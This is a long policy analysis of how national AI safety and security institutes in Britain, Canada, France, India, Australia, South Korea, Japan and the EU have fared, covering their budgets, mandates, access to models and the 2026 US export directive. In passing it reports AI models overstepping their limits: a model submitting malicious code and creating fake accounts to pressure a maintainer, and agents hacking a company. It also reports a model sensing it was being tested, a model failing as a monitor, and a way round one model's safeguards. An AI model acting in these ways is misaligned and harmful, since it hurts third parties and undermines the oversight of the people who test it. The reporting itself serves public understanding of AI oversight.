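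Jade Leung, who helped set up the institute, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She left both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also became security adviser to the taskforce and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The government said it would appoint a new AI adviser "in due course".

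By early September, under a Labour government, the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI in Downing Street when the institute began. A similar appointment would be hard to imagine at the US center. Nate Burnikell directs research.

On 12 October the government announced that it would extend two pilots that had used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers would also explore how companies might report serious incidents and near misses, and whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers services such as hospitals and utilities, should deal with loss of control.

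This was what remained of Labour's promise of binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The cyber bill mainly regulates services that attackers might disrupt, and the wording about AI committed ministers only to "explore" and "look at" changes. Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but had no legal power to order this.

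### The November letter

Burnham went much further on 30 November, when he presented the directors' letter to a parliamentary committee. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes much of it. The directors wrote that nobody has a method for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They cited Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra indicated in 85 percent of runs that it might be under examination. When testers used the model to check records of another model's behavior, it missed known safety violations in 19 percent of the records, and in 51 percent when it could also read the other model's reasoning.

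The institute had also been measuring AI's hacking ability. It had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Models released since then were improving faster still. The directors concluded that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

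Britain's testers depend on the goodwill of these companies, yet they described the weaknesses of one company's newest model to the prime minister in a document that the public could read a day later. No American official in a similar post has done anything like this since 2024.

The letter is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked the institute to publish it. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and had four principles ready to announce. He also wanted AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, where he hopes for an agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The letter suited that plan so well that Downing Street and the institute very likely coordinated its timing.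 That does not make the warning wrong, but a letter that embarrassed the prime minister who received it would be stronger evidence of independence.

The announcement gave the institute the new task of publishing proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

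### The money

In 2023 Sunak's government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, so that sum is hard to compare with later annual budgets. The clearest figures start with the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute. In October DSIT (2025), the science department, published the yearly amounts.

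| Financial year | Institute's planned budget |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million |

That was a 9 percent cut in the first year, followed by a freeze. If prices rose 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, 16 percent less than the institute had then. According to a footnote, the money would "maintain current operations". Starmer's government was protecting the institute but had no plans to expand it. The department's total research budget was growing faster than inflation, and the same table showed funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk science projects, more than doubling to £400 million a year. The department described all its figures as a guide and reserved the right to move money between programs.

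A year later, on 24 October 2026, Burnham's government announced an additional £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying over how many years. If all of it arrives by 2029/30, the institute's funding for the four years from 2026/27 will total £360 million, the figure The New York Times reported, and its annual average will rise from £60 million to £90 million.

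The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab's work differs from the institute's, but both will want to hire the few people who understand AI and biology.

### Trouble with Parliament and with developers

The institute's rise annoyed some of those meant to oversee it. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to reply and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away at their party conferences. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions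 to work together with Parliament".

Byrne is a Labour MP, so this was not a partisan attack. The delay overlapped with the move to a new department and may have been ordinary disorder. But no statute requires the institute to report to Parliament. A second warning appeared in The House magazine in October, when Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

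The institute's access to models is the more serious problem. According to Cavanaugh and Singer's *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026), the institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models earlier in 2026. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons. Neither of the government replies quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* denied it. Burnham spoke about AI's risks and opportunities in general, and the Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

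Nobody has publicly explained why Anthropic would have done this. The US government had put export controls on Anthropic's new models that summer, so the company may not have been free to share them abroad. In October the Cabinet Office said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", which suggests the US government had some say. If so, a British law compelling access would not have solved the problem by itself.

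An accident in the institute's testing is another possible reason, though no public evidence connects the two. In July the institute found that models in its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorized actions against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. This did no real harm. The institute published a report on the incident, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) then analyzed why the model had behaved that way. A government body has a strong incentive to keep quiet about such a failure, so these publications are better evidence that the institute is free to publish than the November letter is.

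Even full access before release would come late. Companies use their most capable models internally for months, partly to build the next ones, before any government tester sees them, according to the summary of the directors' letter in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog. Burnham's third principle, independent verification, could include putting experts inside the companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published on its use of AI for safety. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham replied that people in the companies had told him intervention was needed, but he reported no commitment from them.

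### Growth without a statute

Several plausible explanations for the institute's growth apply equally to the US center, which has fared much worse. Both bodies adopted a security framing in 2025. Neither can regulate companies, so industry has had little reason to campaign against them. Both governments have seen AI become more dangerous. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

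The biggest difference is that no party opposes the British institute. Sunak founded it, Labour at first criticised it for lacking power, and Burnham publicly thanked Sunak for creating it. Closing it would save little money and please almost nobody. This fits Greasley and Hanretty's finding that a change of governing party did not put British public bodies at greater risk. The most damaging decision so far came from a minister, Kyle, who removed bias from the institute's remit seven months after the election. Nothing similar happened when Liz Kendall replaced him in September 2025.

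British ministers can also act quickly. Burnham's government moved the institute by press release and used a single Budget to add £120 million to the £240 million already planned for it, whereas a few senators were enough to block the American bills of 2024. This control has helped the institute because ministers have supported it, but it would also make it easy for a hostile government to shrink or close the institute.

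Prime ministers have liked the institute because it is useful to them abroad. Britain has few frontier developers of its own, and the institute gives its government something to offer Washington and the companies. Cavanaugh and Singer call it the anchor of British influence on AI governance. Sunak used it to give the Bletchley summit a lasting result, Starmer's government used it to stress shared security interests, and Burnham is using it to prepare for the G20. The US center is much less useful to a president because American companies already build the models.

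The institute has not yet faced a prime minister who thought it a waste of money or an obstacle to growth, so it is unclear how it would cope with one. The next general election is due by August 2029, and the current spending plans end the following March, so whoever wins will set the institute's next budget. By then it may have become identified with Burnham, much as the US center was with Biden. Boin and colleagues' study of New Deal agencies suggests that closeness to a leader protects a body for only about its first four years.

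### The six measures

| Measure | July 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Directorate of the science department, without a statute | Under the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, without a statute |
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| Mandate | Misuse, social harms including bias, safeguards, loss of control | Bias removed; crime and international standards added |
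| Money | £100 million announced for its predecessor | £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million |
| Staff and leadership | About 30 technical researchers | Roughly 100 employees in May 2026; two directors and a vice-chair |
| Freedom to publish | Results on five unnamed models | Results on named American models, and on a failure in its own tests |

The institute has more money and staff than it did when Labour took over, and it publishes more revealing results. Its legal position has not improved. A minister could still change anything listed in the table without a vote in Parliament, and the companies could still refuse to show the institute their models.

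## Canada, France, India and Australia after the US reversal

Britain and the United States took "safety" out of their institutes' names in 2025. Canada kept the word, and India and Australia chose it for new institutes after Trump had returned to office. France avoided the choice, because French uses *sécurité* for both safety and security. (For the same reason, the Canadian institute is a "safety" institute only in English.)

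Like Washington, all four governments were keener to promote AI than to regulate it. Domestic politics explains most of this better than US influence does, even though the timing makes US influence look likely.

### Canada under Trudeau and Carney

The innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched the Canadian institute on 12 November 2024, a week after Trump's election. Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* welcomed it but asked what role safety would play in Canada's wider AI strategy.

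The Canadian institute's founding budget was C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That is C$10 million a year, or a little over £5 million, less than a tenth of the British institute's planned budget. The Logic reported that more than half of the five-year total, C$27 million, went to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that funds research. A small office in the innovation department kept control of the research agenda and dealings with foreign partners.

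Justin Trudeau announced his resignation in January 2025 and suspended Parliament, which killed a bill to regulate high-impact AI systems. Canada's AI safety institute did not depend on the bill, so it continued. Mark Carney took over in March, won an election in April largely by promising to stand up to Trump, and appointed Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon soon promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to The Logic's *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says*. Instead, the government would use Canadian-made AI and encourage businesses to adopt the technology.

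Vance had said much the same in Paris four months earlier, but Canada's government had just won an election by opposing Trump and had little reason to imitate him. Canada also had its own problem, as it was slow to use AI despite being good at inventing it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that only 12 percent of Canadian businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI.

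Low trust gave Solomon a reason to keep the institute. In a committee transcript published by the Government of Canada, he listed it under the heading "protect", said that "trust underpins everything", and described the institute as something "we launched". Elizabeth Kelly's similar defense of the American institute did not persuade Republicans, who were hostile to the Biden administration's project. In Canada, the party that launched the institute was still in power, and Solomon could take credit for it.

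### What the Canadian institute does

The Canadian institute has so far been more a funder of research than a testing laboratory. In June 2025 it announced ten projects with grants of $100,000 each, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. One, led by Yoshua Bengio, looks for hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Others cover foreign interference, AI agents and the risk that models memorize private information. The next month the institute pledged $1 million to the British institute's Alignment Project, as much as its first round of grants at home, as BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported.

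Solomon's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, described the rest of the institute's work in its *Question Period Note*, a briefing for parliamentary questions. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 projects with the National Research Council, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and autonomous agents. It had also signed a memorandum with Cohere, Canada's leading developer of large models, and was contributing tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a joint exercise led by Singapore and Britain. The note gives no staff number and lists no assessment of a named frontier model by the institute alone.

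Two larger projects, announced in November 2025, are good evidence that Ottawa was not copying its allies. One deals with AI-generated material in the courts, and the other with bias against speakers of minority dialects. Canada was funding work on misinformation and bias after the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework and Britain had taken bias out of its institute's remit.

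On 4 June 2026 Carney launched a national strategy, AI for All, which aims to raise business adoption of AI to 60 percent by 2034 (Prime Minister of Canada (2026)). The government promised $50 million to expand the institute's capabilities, including "transparent evaluations of AI models". If that money is new and spread over five years, it would double the institute's annual budget to about $20 million.

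| Canadian federal commitment | Amount | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's founding budget | $50 million over five years | 2024 |
| Expansion of the institute | $50 million | June 2026 |
| Program to help artists and other creators use AI | $50 million | June 2026 |
| AI projects in health | $200 million | June 2026 |
| Bengio's work on safer AI | $150 million | By September 2026 |
| AI in federal departments and services | $1 billion | November 2026 |

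The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026) gives the figure for Bengio's work, which is three times that for the institute's expansion. Solomon cited Bengio's work when a reporter asked whether Canada was leading on AI safety, which suggests that he sees an outside scientist, rather than the government's own testers, as Canada's main contribution. A later government could not rename or redirect an independent project as easily as an office in a ministry, but the project and the institute will compete for the same few specialists.

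The budget containing the November money for departments keeps the government on course to shrink the public service by 10 percent by 2029, according to *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026). An office inside a department has to compete for the remaining posts, and the institute's promised expansion will be hard to deliver without more staff.

The Canadian institute's independence could also come under strain. The strategy commits the government to building up Canadian AI companies, buying from them, and creating a certificate for trustworthy AI products. If the institute's tests found a serious weakness in a model from Cohere, that would embarrass a company the institute's own department is trying to promote. Presenting the institute as a source of public trust has protected it under Carney, but that justification works best when its test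 results are reassuring.

### France, India and Australia

François Bayrou's government announced France's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. The prime minister's defense and security secretariat runs it with the economy ministry. Its members are existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory, and a unit of data scientists who help regulators examine online platforms. The government asked them to study risks to national security, support the application of AI rules, and test the performance and reliability of models. It said it did not create a new legal body because France already had the expertise and needed only to bring it together.

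That design suited a country whose governments kept falling. Bayrou lost a confidence vote in September 2025, and his successor, Sébastien Lecornu, resigned in October hours after naming a cabinet, then returned within days. An incoming prime minister had almost nothing to cut, since the institute's members have their own budgets and would continue without it. In 2026 the institute contributed to the international network's papers on open questions in testing. But such a body could also fade without anyone deciding to close it, because its members could stop giving it their time.

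India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump's inauguration. The institute is part of the IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission and assigns research to universities and other partners. The ministry wanted safety tools suited to India's own data, languages and social conditions, and projects already under way included work on reducing bias and auditing algorithms. Vaishnaw presented the institute alongside plans for an Indian foundation model, so from the start it was part of a drive to build AI.

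When India's cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, it set aside only about 205 million rupees for "safe and trusted AI" out of nearly 104 billion, or 0.2 percent. In November 2025 the ministry published guidelines that included the principle "innovation over restraint", relied mainly on existing laws, and gave the institute an advisory role. The wording resembles Washington's, but Indian ministers were wary of new AI legislation well before Trump's return. Narendra Modi has been prime minister since 2014, so the institute has not yet faced a change of government.

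American influence is easiest to suspect in Australia. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. After Labor won re-election in May 2025, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replaced Husic with Tim Ayres, and in August the government's Productivity Commission urged ministers to pause the guardrails. Ayres announced an AI Safety Institute that November, with A$29.9 million in funding. A week later the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws.

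Trump had threatened tariffs that summer against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies, which may have made ministers more cautious. But the commission objected that rules would hold back productivity, and Australian governments hardly needed American influence to make that argument. Australia had also promised an institute before Trump's election, by joining the Seoul statement of May 2024, and had since belonged to the international network without one.

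The Australian institute, part of the industry department, is to monitor and test new AI capabilities and advise regulators on gaps in the law. Ministers reasoned that existing laws could deal with most harms if regulators understood the technology. The government can therefore cite the institute when critics ask why it dropped the guardrails, and politicians who dislike regulation have a reason to keep the institute. Britain's Labour government similarly postponed its AI law while protecting its institute.

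### The export directive of June 2026

Interest in national testing grew in April 2026, when the British institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She wanted Britain to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, though not at the expense of its relationship with the United States. A month later, Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share findings on new models' hacking abilities, develop testing practices together and perhaps exchange staff (ADS, *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*, 2026).

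On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everybody.

The official reason for the US directive was national security. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute. The warning to officials reportedly came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according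 to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. The letter treated access to a model over the internet as an export, although the department had previously advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not one. It applied to every foreign person instead of only those in countries such as China and Russia. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

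Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. The Next Web reported that a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of this. At the G7 summit in Évian, President Macron led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). The Commerce Department granted the first exemptions on 26 June, none of them to allied governments. It cleared Mythos 5 for certain partners, which Anthropic described as American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained restricted to a small approved group, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

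Losing access to a model for eighteen days did limited damage, but foreign politicians now knew that Washington could cut off access again. Carney blamed "overreliance on certain models" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). In France, Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella, from rival parties, both called for AI sovereignty (Shamir, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). The New Statesman (2026) warned that Britain and similar countries might be locked out of some technologies entirely.

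### Whether the shock helped the institutes

Britain's experience suggests that a national institute offers little protection against a cut-off. Its institute was the strongest outside the United States and, according to Anthropic, had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Britain still lost the model on the same evening as countries with no institute. The order apparently followed a private company's warning rather than a finding by government testers, and it made no exception for allied governments' testers.

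An institute is more useful after a shutdown, when a government that wants to depend less on one supplier has to judge the alternatives, including Chinese open-weight models. Few ministries can do that without specialists. Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk", the danger of running important services on a single provider's model. Spreading that risk means testing more models, which is a good argument for the Canadian institute's expansion. It was not the original reason, because Carney had announced the money eight days before the directive. The Australian agreement and Kendall's appeal to middle powers also came before the directive.

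Most of the direct response to the directive concerned supply. Governments and investors discussed domestic computing power, homegrown developers and exemptions from American controls, which cost far more than testing. Shortly before Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that the new team wanted to reduce dependence on the United States in some way but did not see AI as a priority.

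By September, when AI safety returned to the agenda, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had hacked the start-up Hugging Face, and leaders of several large AI companies had said that development should slow down. L'Écho de Laval's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026) reported that Solomon and other G7 ministers discussed a "technology stability board" to assess models before release. No government had set up such a board, but Carney had suggested modeling it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations.

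Smaller agreements followed. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed their institutes' 2024 partnership, adding regular exchanges on new capabilities and possible joint tests (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)). The two countries will share some sensitive information through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. The statement includes no plan for keeping access to American models.

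France went further on 9 November with a declaration that had both "safety" and "security" in its title. The summit it had hosted 21 months earlier had neither word in its name. The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models for both misuse and loss of control, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format.

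That promise would increase freedom to publish if the French and Canadian institutes kept it, since neither has a record like Britain's of reporting on named American models. But the declaration is voluntary, and Britain, Germany, India and Australia were not among its first signatories. Middle powers therefore cooperate through overlapping agreements with different members, and the British institute is the partner others seek most often.

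American unreliability has strengthened the case for having national testers, but it has done more to encourage cooperation than to raise the institutes' budgets. Sharing British expertise is much cheaper for Canada or Australia than building an equivalent, and a new minister in either country would find it awkward to abandon a signed agreement with an ally. Relying on Britain does leave both countries exposed to decisions made elsewhere. If the US government limited what the British institute could see, or Britain lost interest in sharing its expertise, the Canadian and Australian institutes would have few frontier results of their own.

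## South Korea, Japan and the EU: institutes with a firmer base in law

South Korea, Japan and the EU have all passed AI laws since 2024, so they are a good test of whether legislation protects an institute. The laws vary widely in how much support they give an institute. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office duties and powers over companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act has one article on its institute, and Japan's AI Promotion Act has no chapter on its own.

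### South Korea

The Korean institute opened on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. Six days later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly voted the decree down within hours and impeached Yoon on 14 December. It passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December, the day before it also impeached the acting president.

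The act could pass in such a month because both sides had helped to write it. It merged 19 bills, five from Yoon's party, 12 from the opposition and two from both, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). Lee Jae-myung's Democratic Party led that opposition. When Lee became president in June 2025, the institute was already included in a law that his party had largely drafted, whereas Trump had inherited an institute that a Democratic administration had created alone.

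Agreement between the parties is a better explanation than the statute for why the institute survived its first months under Lee, because the statute did not take effect until 22 January 2026.

Article 12, which covers the institute, also protects it less than English-language summaries suggest. Under the Korean text as enacted, the science minister "may" operate an institute, so a minister could stop without breaking the act. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors lighter regulation, describes the article as establishing the institute, and the Stimson Center describes the act as calling for one. The government was slow to set up a sister body, the AI Policy Center, which opened on 30 June 2026, five months after the act took effect, according to 강 (2026), *인공지능정책센터 출범*.

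If a minister does run an institute, the act makes it responsible for analyzing risks, developing safety tests and standards, and cooperating internationally. The act sets no budget or staff number. ITIF urged the Assembly to let the institute test AI systems after their release and publish the results, instead of placing the act's special duties on developers of the largest models.

The Assembly has amended the act under Lee, but mainly for purposes other than the safety institute. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) reported that the amendment combined nine bills, gave a legal basis to a new national AI research institute and wrote the new name of the president's AI committee into law. Lee's government had already renamed that committee by decree in September 2025. The article on the safety institute is still in the list that the Ministry of Science and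 ICT (2026) published after the amendment. The government sets out how to designate and run the institute in an enforcement decree, which the cabinet can change without asking the Assembly. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation* summarizes a draft of the decree.

Lee's government has left the institute alone and put most of its effort into building a Korean AI industry. The committee's plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), has 12 strategic areas, including computing infrastructure, talent, defense and culture, but none is named for safety.

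The budget shows the same priorities. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, October 2026) reports figures that Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained from the science ministry. Of the 9.43 trillion won the ministry planned for 2027, about 6.15 trillion was for models, computing and data, and 27.4 billion, or roughly $18 million, was for AI safety and trust. The safety money also has to cover deepfakes and ethics, so the institute gets only part of it.

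South Korea had no safety budget in 2023, and the 2027 plan raised it by 36 percent in a year. But spending on performance and infrastructure rose by 116 percent in the same plan, and its ratio to safety spending has grown from 36 to 1 in 2024 to 224 to 1. The ministry responded to Lee Ju-hee's criticism by promising new safety measures in December, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December with about 9.4 trillion won for AI, as 김 (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*.

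Staffing has been the institute's main weakness since it opened. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that it started with eight people on loan from its host and planned to grow to 18 by January 2025 and eventually to about 30. In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, another Democratic lawmaker, said that only six people did technical evaluations (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). That figure excludes policy researchers and other staff, so it does not mean that the institute has shrunk, but six evaluators cannot test many models.

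Lee Jeong-heon sponsored one of the 19 bills behind the act. Both lawmakers belong to the president's party, and both wanted the institute to have more resources. With their support, the institute is in little danger of closing, though they have not been able to get it much money.

Kim Myung-joo has directed the institute since it opened, through martial law and a change of ruling party. In an interview for its second anniversary, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), Kim said the institute had run safety tests for the government's program to develop Korean foundation models, helped assess AI systems for the technology company Kakao and for the National Assembly before they went into use, and studied the safety of AI agents with a Singaporean research body. The same model can score differently when tested in Korean and in English, so results from abroad are not enough.

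The institute is also doing more about everyday harms. Eighty members of the public now report AI errors to it, and it checks the reports and passes them on to companies. It hopes to open a complaints portal early in 2027. It has also asked the government for a sealed facility where Korean companies can test models without risk to outside networks. The government did not need to change Article 12 for any of this.

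Kim's main complaint was about access. The institute cannot approve or stop a release, and companies do not invite it to test a model just because it wants to. Kim wanted to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. The Korean institute has its own article in the law, but two years after its founding it depends on developers' goodwill just as the British one does. Its tests of the state-backed Korean models are also awkward, because a bad result would embarrass the ministry that funds both.

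### Japan

Japan's institute has been part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency since February 2024. The agency dates from 1970 and exists by statute, but the law does not require it to have an AI safety institute. The economy ministry sets the agency's goals for several years at a time and could leave the institute out of the next set.

Japan's institute spreads responsibility across 12 ministries and agencies and five related organizations, according to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Its secretariat is inside the agency, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A new minister who wanted to close the institute would therefore have to deal with many colleagues first. Sharing responsibility may also make it harder to find one minister who will fight for its budget.

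The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed under Shigeru Ishiba in 2025, did not change this. Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025) lists chapters on general provisions, basic policies, a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters. The act did give the government a regular occasion to discuss the institute, since the prime minister chairs the headquarters and the plan sets priorities for every ministry.

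Sanae Takaichi, who succeeded Ishiba in October 2025, told the headquarters on 19 December that "AI will dictate our national power", according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025). The article also reported plans to invest more than 1 trillion yen in AI and to host a summit that would discuss its risks. The draft national plan that month called for the government to double the institute's staff of about 30 "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reported that Takaichi planned to expand the institute further, to close to the size of its British counterpart, which the article put at around 200 people, with a focus on security and evaluation.

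Japan's institute started very small. In a briefing paper that argued for strengthening it, the Cabinet Office counted 31 staff, including people who also held jobs at the host agency or the research institute RIKEN. It listed 380 million yen, about $2.5 million, from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. It said Japan had far less money and far fewer staff than Britain or the United States, and needed to catch up in order to lead on international rules.

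It is unclear how much of the expansion has happened. Lee Jeong-heon's criticism of the Korean institute in September 2026 included a comparison that listed Japan among the countries adding specialists and computing power, so growth had probably begun. The comparison does not show that the staff has doubled to 60, let alone reached 200. The government could also reach either target by using people on loan from other bodies, which would add less capacity than the number implied.

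Takaichi's interest in the institute fits an economic program. In a national plan published in July, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) noted that the country had fallen further behind in AI use and private investment during 2025. The office wanted companies of every size to use more AI, and listed control, management and policies for "safety and security" among the things that would make this possible. The Canadian government makes a similar case for its own institute.

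The institute has kept publishing under all three prime ministers. It set up a task force on test environments in October 2025, the month Takaichi took office, and reported the findings the next spring in its *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026). It also published an annual survey of the field, the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Among the institute's achievements, the Cabinet Office singled out its guides to evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) and its leadership of joint tests in the international network. This work is useful, but because the institute mostly publishes guides, it has not yet seen how the government would react to bad news about an important company.

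### The EU

The AI Act, passed a few months after the Commission set up the AI Office, defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. A future Commission could therefore rename the Office, split it or merge it with another unit, as long as someone still did its work.

The work itself is much better protected. Under the act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other member of the international network has powers like these. The AI Office can order the kind of access that Kim Myung-joo hopes to get through diplomacy.

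Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission, which took office in December 2024, put more weight on competitiveness than her first. Henna Virkkunen took over digital policy with "tech sovereignty" in her title, and in February 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm that AI causes. The AI Office stayed in the same directorate under the same head, Lucilla Sioli. In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, and the rules on general-purpose models applied from 2 August as planned.

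Four months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a regulation to amend the act after all, as part of the "digital omnibus", a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal on the AI Act changes on 7 May 2026, the Council adopted them on 29 June, and the AI Office's new powers applied from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

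For companies, the omnibus mostly meant more time. It postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Providers of generative systems already on the market before August 2026 also got longer to label their output, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains (AKOS is Slovenia's communications regulator). For the AI Office, it meant more power:

- The Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company developed both. A chatbot that Google builds on its own Gemini model falls to the Office, while one that a bank builds on Gemini stays with national authorities.
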